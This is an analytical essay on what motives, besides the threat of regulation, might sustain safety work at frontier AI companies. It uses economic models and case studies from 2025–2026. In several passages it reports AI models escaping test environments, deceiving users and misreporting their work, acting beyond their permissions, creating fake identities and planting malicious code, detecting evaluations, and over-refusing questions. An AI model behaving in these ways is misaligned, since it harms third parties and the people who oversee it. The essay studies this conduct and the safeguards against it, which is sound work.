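# Motives other than regulatory threat that could sustain frontier AI safety effort

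## Why AI companies might do safety work that no law requires

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. To make those models less dangerous, they employ safety researchers, test models before release, block some kinds of misuse and publish reports on the risks they find. Until recently almost no law obliged them to do any of this, and much of it still goes further than the law requires.

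AI companies may do safety work that no law requires because they hope to head off regulation. They feel a regulatory threat when they expect binding safety rules to follow if they do too little voluntarily, and safety work can make those rules look unnecessary. If that is the main motive, the work should shrink when the threat fades. Recent changes in US policy come close to testing this. In 2025 the federal government gave up most of its plans to regulate AI, and in 2026 it began to press the companies again by other means. Whether safety work can outlast such swings depends on what other reasons companies have to do it.

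### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort is anything a company spends or forgoes to lower the risk of harm from its models. It comes in five kinds:

- research into how models work and how to make them behave as their developers intend;
- testing, for example of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network;
- safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves away from the model itself;
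- disclosure, including the system card, a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards;
- restraint, which means delaying, limiting or withholding a model or a line of development for safety reasons.

Publishing a system card takes some staff time, but holding back a finished model can mean losing months of revenue and falling behind competitors. A company under pressure might therefore keep publishing system cards long after it has stopped holding models back.

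A motive can sustain a lot of work on reliability and none on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or an AI agent deleting a customer's files, are frequent and mostly limited. The victims are usually users, who can complain, cancel or sue. Most victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers, and no company could pay for the damage. A bank that buys a model cares a great deal about whether it leaks account data, but has little commercial reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

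Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. An intrusion of this sort harms a particular third party, who may sue. It is also a small version of the loss of control that people who study catastrophic risk worry about.

### Self-regulation as a way to avoid regulation

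The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out the logic of the regulatory-threat account for polluting firms, having first circulated the argument as a 1998 working paper. Their model has firms that pollute and consumers who buy the product but dislike the pollution. Consumers can press the government for stricter rules, but doing so is expensive, because they must inform themselves, find one another and lobby. The game has three stages:

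1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The model treats the choice as binding, like a cleaner process built into a factory.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the contest determines how much more the firms must cut.
3. Firms produce and sell, each choosing its output in the light of what the others produce.

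Firms look ahead to the second stage. Write V for the voluntary cut and T(V) for the total cut that would follow if consumers fought after seeing V. Let U be the value of a given cut to a consumer, m(V) the amount each consumer would spend on lobbying, and f each consumer's share of the fixed cost of getting organised. Consumers stay out of politics when

U(V) ≥ U(T(V)) − m(V) − f

Consumers compare what they already have with what a political fight would bring them, minus its cost. As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth $10 to each consumer and winning it would cost each of them $4. A voluntary cut by the firms worth $6 to each consumer is then enough to keep them from fighting for the law. If the cost of winning rises to $8, a cut worth $2 is enough, and if it rises to $10, the firms don't need to do anything.

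Firms in this model overinvest, meaning they clean up more than would be profitable if nobody could threaten them. Without a threat they would cut no pollution, because a cleaner process brings no profit by itself. A company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market normally tries to make entry less rewarding. Here the firms' spending makes consumers better off whether they fight or not, but it deters them from fighting because it raises the value of staying out by more than it raises the value of fighting.

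A stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary effort, however. When political action is very easy for consumers, buying them off may cost firms too much, and firms may make no voluntary effort and fight instead. When it is very hard, consumers are "blockaded": they would not organise even if firms did nothing, so firms do nothing. Between these extremes, effort falls steadily as political action becomes harder. Firms that cannot coordinate also have a free-rider problem, since each would like the others to pay for keeping the regulator away. Maxwell and colleagues show that some voluntary effort still occurs, though under a narrower range of conditions, because a firm will contribute when its own share decides whether the whole attempt succeeds.

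A federal government that refuses to regulate AI makes rules harder to win. Under this model, voluntary safety effort should then fall, possibly to nothing. However, the model assumes that voluntary action is binding, which fits AI poorly. An AI company can shrink a testing team within weeks, whereas a factory keeps its cleaner process when the politics change. If anything, AI safety effort should fall faster than pollution control would as the threat of regulation fades.

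The three economists studied 17 toxic chemicals whose American releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Because the threat of regulation is hard to observe, they used a proxy, the combined membership of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council per head of each state's population. A state with many members has voters who care about pollution and an organisation that can start a campaign cheaply. Pollution might itself affect membership, so the economists first estimated membership from other features of a state, such as education and voting, then used that estimate to explain releases per dollar of manufacturing shipments. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases, and the relationship was highly statistically significant.

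The finding fits the theory, but the proxy captures more than regulatory threat. A state with many conservationists also has customers who may shun a polluter and employees who may object to working for one. The paper's supporting evidence has the same weakness. One study it cites found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day in 1989 when the government first published their toxic releases. Another found that the companies with the largest falls later cut emissions more than their peers. Investors may have feared new rules, but they may equally have feared lawsuits or lost sales.

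Thomas Lyon, one of the three, later gave the political motive more weight than these other motives. In a 2003 article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, he judged that cost savings and "green" consumers played only modest parts in corporate environmentalism. The leading example of the political motive was Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that the American chemical industry created after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, partly to forestall government intervention. But Lyon also described how DuPont used voluntary action to bring regulation about. In 1988 the company offered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, which showed regulators that a phase-out was feasible. DuPont led the market in substitutes and gained most from the stricter treaty that followed. An AI company with strong safeguards could likewise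 welcome rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Its safety effort would then have a regulatory motive even though the company was not trying to avoid regulation.

### The retreat of 2025 and its limits

The closest thing to a federal safety rule was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes both the revocation and the administration's later change of course.

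In May 2025 the House of Representatives tried to stop the states from filling the gap by passing a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that month the White House released America's AI Action Plan. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, describes the plan as framing AI policy almost exclusively around an "arms race", and as calling for curbs on state regulation and the removal of barriers to innovation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 Arbel, a law professor, still saw little organised political appetite for mandates or prohibitions.

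The threat of regulation weakened in 2025 but did not disappear, because European and state law stayed in place and in some respects grew. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and it obliges developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. In September California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, state legislatures kept acting in the absence of federal law, though mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. After the Senate vote, companies knew that the states would remain free to do so. A company that kept up its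 safety work in 2025 may therefore have been responding to European or Californian law. Some of that work also became mandatory, and a safety framework that California requires is weak evidence of any motive except compliance.

### Federal pressure returns in 2026

Federal attitudes changed as models became better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington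 lobbying firm BGR.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and its opening section rejects stifling innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned clients that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggested that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stayed out risked national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation.

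Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented".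 By the end of June, OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

In the pollution model, a whole industry faces a slow political process, and each firm can hope that others will avert it. An export control takes effect against one company overnight, so free-riding on rivals' safety effort does not protect that company. But the company can hardly know how much effort is enough. As late as October the administration had not published its access framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that even the list of models it covers was unclear. A company in this position might put its effort into whatever officials ask for.

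The government's next step was a bargain with the whole industry. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose subtitle is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Each company promised four layers of control:

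- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports on an accord to which the signatories attached no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. But the accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. According to the article, the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to.

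Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the White House task force on AI took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. In December the task force obtained dates from the six companies for their pledges. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim for a first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

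It is hard to say how much the threat of regulation motivated the Joint Commitment. In the *Regulation* article, Lyon observed that industries tend to regulate themselves when that threat is strong, whereas American governments tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when political resistance has ruled out anything stronger. Trump's opposition to legislation makes the Joint Commitment look like a sponsored programme, which Lyon thought could weaken the incentive to self-regulate. The June export controls suggest a stronger threat, since every signatory had seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. The threat in late 2026 was probably real, but it was more a threat of executive action against a particular company than of a general safety law.

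### Five other motives

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes that safe products are usually good business, and that companies and their employees may also want safety for its own sake. It warns that competition weakens these motives, because a company that would prefer to be careful may believe it has to reach the market first.

Five motives besides regulatory threat could sustain safety effort. A company may want to protect its reputation, since the public would turn against a reckless developer. It may fear liability, since a court can make it pay for harm that no regulator has forbidden. Its business customers may refuse to buy models that are insecure or unpredictable. Its staff, especially the researchers rivals want to hire, may leave if it neglects safety. Its founders may believe that advanced AI could kill a great many people and be willing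 to give up some profit to reduce that risk.

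## What each motive predicts, and how to tell them apart

Any of the six motives could lead a company to test its models and publish system cards. They differ in what else the company would do and what would make it stop. The table describes how a company with only one of these motives would behave.

| Motive | Kinds of safety effort it supports | What makes effort rise or fall | Which companies should do most | Does effort that nobody outside sees survive? | What would count against it |
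|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory threat | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, whatever tests officials ask for; restraint if officials can block a release | Bills, elections, executive orders, export controls | Those that officials watch most closely or that new rules would hurt most | Rarely, unless officials can inspect it | Effort holds up through a long retreat by all the relevant governments |
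| Reputation | Safeguards against harms that make the news; disclosure that the public notices | Scandals, press coverage, opinion polls | Those with well-known consumer products | Only where its absence could cause a public scandal | Well-known companies do no more than obscure ones, and scandals change nothing |
| Liability | Safeguards against harm to people who could sue; testing that shows reasonable care | Lawsuits, court rulings, insurance terms | Those with many users and enough money to be worth suing | Yes, where it prevents injuries that victims could trace to the company | Large court awards leave effort unchanged |
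| Business customers | Reliability, data security, control over what AI agents do | Contract terms, lost accounts, security reviews | Those that sell mainly to businesses | Yes, where customers audit it or would notice failures | Companies that sell to businesses do no more than those that sell to consumers |
| Staff | Safety research, computing power for safety teams, restraint that researchers ask for | Resignations, open letters, rivals' job offers | Those that depend most on researchers who care about safety | Yes, because employees see it | Researchers leave in protest and the company neither changes course nor struggles to hire |
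| Founders' beliefs | Research on catastrophic risk; restraint that loses money | New evidence of danger, a change of leadership, a rival pulling ahead | Those whose founders feared catastrophe early and still control the company | Yes | Work on catastrophic risk stops once it brings no commercial or political benefit |

Real companies have several motives at once, so a finding in the last column weakens an explanation without ruling it out.

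Employees and some business customers can reward safety work that the public never hears about, because employees see inside the company and those customers have the right to audit it. The effect of liability is harder to predict. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to run safety tests, since they prevent injuries, but it may prefer not to record the results, which can become evidence in court.

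Founders' beliefs are the hardest motive to test. A founder who fears catastrophe may hold a model back, or may rush it out to keep a careless rival from leading the field, so neither choice is evidence of that fear. Research funding offers a firmer test, because leaders who expect a catastrophe should keep funding work on catastrophic risk even in years when they refuse to slow down.

### Why persistence is weak evidence

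Checking whether companies kept up their safety work after the threat of regulation faded is a weaker test of the regulatory-threat account than it seems, because the result depends on how motives combine.

Suppose first that motives add up. A company chooses an amount of safety effort, e. Each motive makes every unit of effort worth a fixed sum to the company, while the total cost is e²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The company adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when e equals the sum of the motives' values per unit. In invented numbers, let the regulatory threat be worth 4 per unit and all the other motives together 8:

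- with the full threat, e = 4 + 8 = 12;
- if the threat falls to 1, e = 1 + 8 = 9, a drop of 25%;
- if the threat disappears, e = 8, a drop of a third.

Now suppose that each motive sets a minimum, so a company that meets the strictest demand satisfies all the others too. Again in invented numbers, regulators and business customers both demand a safety effort of 8, nobody demands more, and the company does 8. If the threat of regulation vanishes, the company still does 8 because customers demand it. The threat would have been enough to produce all of that effort by itself, but an observer who saw no change might conclude that it had never mattered. This is overdetermination, where several motives would each be enough to produce the same conduct.

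A measured fall in effort is also ambiguous. If the strictest demand sets the level of effort, and regulators demand 12 while customers demand 9, removing the regulatory threat lowers effort from 12 to 9, the same 25% fall as in the additive example. But customers had no influence on effort before the fall, whereas in the additive example the other motives accounted for two thirds of it. The difference matters for raising effort, because stronger customer pressure always helps if motives add up, but if the strictest demand decides, it has no effect until customers demand more than everyone else.

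Motives for safety work at AI companies probably overlap in some cases and add up in others. One security certificate or system card can satisfy a regulator, a bank and a journalist, so it only has to be good enough for the strictest of them. Motives seem to add up more in research budgets, since each further reason to care about safety can justify another team.

There are other reasons why persistence is weak evidence. A company that expects the threat to return may keep its safety staff through a quiet year, because rebuilding a team is slow. Models also become more capable each year, which gives customers, staff and founders more to worry about. Steady effort may therefore still be much lower than it would have been had the threat remained.

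Lyon and Maxwell, two of the economists behind the pollution model, met the same difficulty with corporate environmentalism. They wrote in the magazine Resources that even people who believe in corporate altruism admit that most green actions can also be viewed as strategy. They therefore defined environmental responsibility as any environmentally friendly action that the law does not require, whatever the motive. This definition is enough for studying whether the actions do good, but not for predicting how long they will last, because that depends on the motive.

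### Four tests

Timing is the simplest test. If a motive drives effort, a change in the motive should come before the change in effort. OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 shows the limits of this test, because more than one possible motive preceded it. In July its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. But TechSpot, a technology news site, noted that the announcement also came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against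 companies that failed to slow down.

Given the order of events, the regulatory threat remains a possible explanation. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. If that pause began before the senator spoke, the senator's threat cannot have caused it, although it might still explain the public announcement. The date of an action is therefore better evidence of its motive than the date of its announcement.

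Timing is most useful for telling motives apart when an event affects only one of them, such as a court ruling that makes AI developers liable for their agents, or an election. An escaped model is a poor test because it creates bad publicity, potential lawsuits, worried customers and staff, and possibly political pressure, all at about the same time.

Another test is to compare companies. The threat of federal regulation faded for all of them in 2025, but they differed in how much they depended on business customers and on researchers who care about safety. If customers sustain safety effort, companies that sell mainly to businesses should have cut it less than the others. The test should compare changes in effort, because the level also reflects a company's size and age.

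With only about five frontier companies, though, one unusual company can decide the result. The motives also tend to occur together. Founders who fear catastrophe attract researchers who share that fear, and the company's reputation for caution then attracts cautious buyers. If such a company does the most safety work, at least three motives could explain why.

Hidden safety work can help distinguish motives that depend on others noticing from those that don't. A company that cares only about what the public thinks has no reason to pay for work that the public will never discover. The work must also go beyond what the law requires, because compliance is weak evidence of voluntary motives. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes the practices it uses to meet California's and the EU's requirements from internal practices that exceed them.

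Some of OpenAI's internal measures look like hidden effort. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and required each model to pass them before employees could use it. It also began to monitor the full written reasoning of Astra and similar models during development, and few outsiders could tell if it quietly dropped half of that monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

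Two things weaken this as evidence. OpenAI published the measures, so it got some credit for them. Monitoring also prevents escapes that would become public, which gives a company worried about its reputation or lawsuits a reason to pay for it. Work on risks that nobody would trace back to the company would be better evidence, but researchers can seldom study it until a former employee, an outside auditor or a court reveals it.

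A costly signal reveals a company's motive because a company without that motive would not pay for it. Suppose that delaying a finished model by a month costs $300 million in lost sales. A company that wants only good publicity, and values it at $100 million, will release the model. A company that values the publicity equally but would pay a further $400 million to avoid the possible harm will wait. Outsiders can therefore tell the two companies apart by whether they delay. If the delay cost only $50 million, both companies would wait and outsiders would learn nothing. If it cost $600 million, neither would wait, so the absence of a costly signal does not prove that a company is unconcerned about safety.

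CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds in October 2023:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, for example to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, as with verification that has to continue for years.
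- **Reducible costs** are also paid up front, but the payer can recover some of them over time.

Instalment costs, such as OpenAI's monitoring, are the most useful for judging whether a motive lasts, because the company can stop paying them when the motive goes. A promise binds a company only as far as its exceptions allow. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This is close to conditional restraint, where a company promises to hold back only if its rivals do the same or are far behind. If OpenAI then held a model back while a rival released one with weaker safeguards, its restraint would be a much stronger signal than restraint without that pressure.

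### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

A company's conduct deserves the most weight as evidence because it costs the company money. Outsiders can sometimes measure a delayed release, a smaller safety team or a change in how long testers get with a model. But conduct shows only that some motive was strong enough to justify the expense, and a researcher needs the tests above to identify which one.

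Internal documents are harder to get and can be better evidence of motive. Executives may state their reasons outright in an email written before the decision and for no outside reader, for example when they weigh a delay against a possible lawsuit. But the documents that reach the public are rarely a fair sample, because opposing lawyers choose the most damaging ones and leakers have their own purposes. Executives who expect their emails to end up in court may also write them with a judge in mind.

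A company that sells shares to the public must give buyers a prospectus, a document that describes its business and finances. US securities law makes the company liable for false or misleading statements in it, so a prospectus is more reliable than a blog post on matters of fact. But the law requires the section on risk factors to cover what could hurt the investment, not the company's motives, and lawyers draft a long list so that no shareholder can later complain that they weren't warned.

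A prospectus might warn, for example, that harmful outputs could damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. That would show that the company regards reputation and liability as real exposures, but not that either one causes its safety work, since it can also respond to them by hiring lawyers, buying insurance or advertising. A prospectus's list of risks also leaves out motives that pose no danger to shareholders. A warning that the company may give up profit for safety would be more informative, because few companies would volunteer that to prospective investors. Even so, the company would only be reserving the right to act on a belief, and readers would have to look at its later conduct to see whether it did.

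Interviews and public statements rank lowest as evidence of motive because they are easy to make and speakers can tailor them to their audience. They are most useful for details that someone else can check, such as who raised a concern and when.

OpenAI's policy statements are consistent with more than one motive. OpenAI has promised to build shared safety standards with other companies "with or without government support", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure their systems. A company that acted only to keep rules away would be unlikely to ask for them, so these statements seem to count against the regulatory-threat account. But a company that expects rules anyway has good reason to help write them, and may hope to gain from them as DuPont did. Lobbying records would help distinguish these motives, since they would show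 whether OpenAI supported specific bills or only the general idea of regulation.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped a model it planned to launch in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it was more deceptive than the model before it and more prone to pushing ahead without asking for permission. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's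 head of safety systems, as wanting development to be safe both inside the company and in products for users.

This was restraint, the most expensive kind of safety effort, and Zeff called it a rare case. But all six motives predict it, so it reveals little about which of them drove OpenAI.

Business customers had the clearest interest in the decision. The model was attractive because it could work alone for longer, but a firm cannot leave an agent unsupervised if it misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. Fear of liability would have led to the same choice, because an agent that reaches into outside services can harm people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* lists the suit among its related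 news.

OpenAI's reputation was fragile after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. Its own researchers had raised the alarm, and some might have resigned or spoken to the press if managers had overruled them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, a founder and the chief executive, had joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders earlier that month in calling for slower development.

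The regulatory threat fits just as well. Three months earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 broke, OpenAI's president signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to promise stronger internal controls while preparing to release a model that had done badly in the company's own tests.

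If cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was very expensive for OpenAI, some of these motives might be too weak to explain the decision. The evidence on cost is mixed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the announcement came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers. On the other hand, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before, so it had other new products. OpenAI also planned to build future versions on the same base model, so it could later recover much of the money it had spent on GPT-6.1.

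Jackson also expected critics to say that OpenAI was only trying to excite investors by making its technology sound powerful. That explanation looks weak, since investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. A company seeking a higher valuation would more likely have delayed the model quietly and blamed technical problems.

Several further facts would help to separate the motives:

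- **When OpenAI decided.** A decision that predates its talks with the White House about the Joint Commitment would weaken the regulatory explanation.
- **Whether the pass mark existed before the results.** If GPT-6.1 failed a test whose threshold OpenAI had already fixed, the real choice came when the company adopted the test. The search for a motive should then move back to that date.
- **Whether employees went on using the model.** Someone who fears losing control of AI should worry about internal use as well. A company worried mainly about customers or the press could keep using the model behind closed doors.
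- **What early business testers reported.** Complaints from large customers before the decision would support the commercial explanation.
- **What the lawyers and insurers advised.** A memo about claims from third parties would point to liability.
- **How hard the researchers had to push.** If managers agreed at once, the fear of losing staff probably mattered less than if they gave way after threats to resign.
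- **How much revenue OpenAI expected to lose.** The larger the forecast loss, the fewer motives could have covered it alone.
- **Whether OpenAI would withhold a model for faults that its users do not notice.** Both of GPT-6.1's reported faults made it a worse product.

The last of these deserves attention because of test results for the released model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, as Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, attacks like these would mostly harm people who aren't OpenAI's customers, and paying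 customers might never hear of them, so restraint in response to such findings would be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than the shelving of GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's other act of restraint that month is easier to interpret. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Customers had little to gain from the pause because the model was still in research. Commercial demand therefore explains the pause poorly, but the other five motives remain possible.

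OpenAI described both decisions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes reported that models must now pass one safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements for evidence slow its releases, but said they give it more confidence to proceed. This is weak evidence of motive because it is a public statement, and EconoTimes reported California's lawsuit on the same day, when OpenAI had good reason to appear careful.

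However, outsiders can check the statement's claim about conduct against the dates of later releases. By the day of the statement, OpenAI had already assigned risk ratings to a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. If the stricter requirements delay releases by no more than a few weeks at a time, many of the six motives could explain why OpenAI accepts them. Fewer could explain longer delays, particularly while a rival was selling the better model.

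## What the companies kept, cut and added in 2025

The threat of federal regulation receded in 2025 while AI companies kept releasing more capable models, so that year is a better test of the six motives than September 2026, when they all pushed companies in the same direction. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons and tested each other's models. But Google and xAI published safety reports late, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some of their promises, and most of the large companies scored lower for transparency than in 2024.

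### Safeguards against biological weapons

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ranks protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, all its earlier models had run under ASL-2. At that level the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. ASL-3 protections have to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

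Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its policy required the higher level once the company could no longer show that a model was well below the danger threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared the measures in advance because it expected a model to reach the threshold soon.

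The measures mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a forbidden field. Anthropic blocks dangerous content in real time using classifiers, which are models trained to recognise it. More powerful classifiers search past conversations for attempts to get around the block. Some users can apply for access without these limits, since legitimate biologists ask some of the same questions.

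OpenAI took a similar step two months later. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" biological and chemical capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The rating was also a precaution, as OpenAI reported in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer would be dangerous.

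These are the clearest cases of added safety effort in 2025, and both concern catastrophic risk. Outsiders can partly check them by trying to get past the safeguards. Both companies acted before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August, although they knew the date in advance. The safeguards are narrow and do little about a model that deceives its users or an agent that exceeds its instructions.

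### The dispute over theft by insiders

On 14 May, eight days before it announced ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The revised policy no longer required the company to be able to prevent theft of model weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them.

Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, welcomed the new protections in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* but objected that a company should not quietly lower a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. Anthropic had little reason to relax the standard days before the release if it already met it, and if it did not, it may have been in breach until it changed the wording. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because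 only Anthropic knew who had access to what. Greenblatt acknowledged that other companies' security commitments were worse.

Anthropic treated protection against insiders as unfinished work. Critics later disputed whether employees of the cloud companies that run Claude count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic's promise covers far fewer of the people who might steal a model.

Anthropic had also promised in September 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. Its May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4.

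Anthropic weakened its promise in May 2025, but its security probably still improved, because ASL-3 demanded more than ASL-2 even after the change. A rating based on published policies would show a decline, and outsiders may not be able to measure the company's security practice.

### Tests before and after release

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, to run more safety tests. A company cannot take weights back once they are public, and users can retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore did the retraining itself, making the models as capable as it could in biology and hacking to see how dangerous they could become. It released them on 5 August. The delay lasted only weeks, but it was one of the year's few public acts of restraint.

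OpenAI described this retraining in a survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI said it had not done such retraining for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, because it does not release that model's weights.

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each company had switched off some of its outer safeguards so the other could test how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o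 and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

It was unusual for direct competitors to let each other look for faults and publish what they found. But the models were already on sale, so bad results could not have delayed their release, and the exercise did not commit either company to repeating it.

### Late and missing system cards

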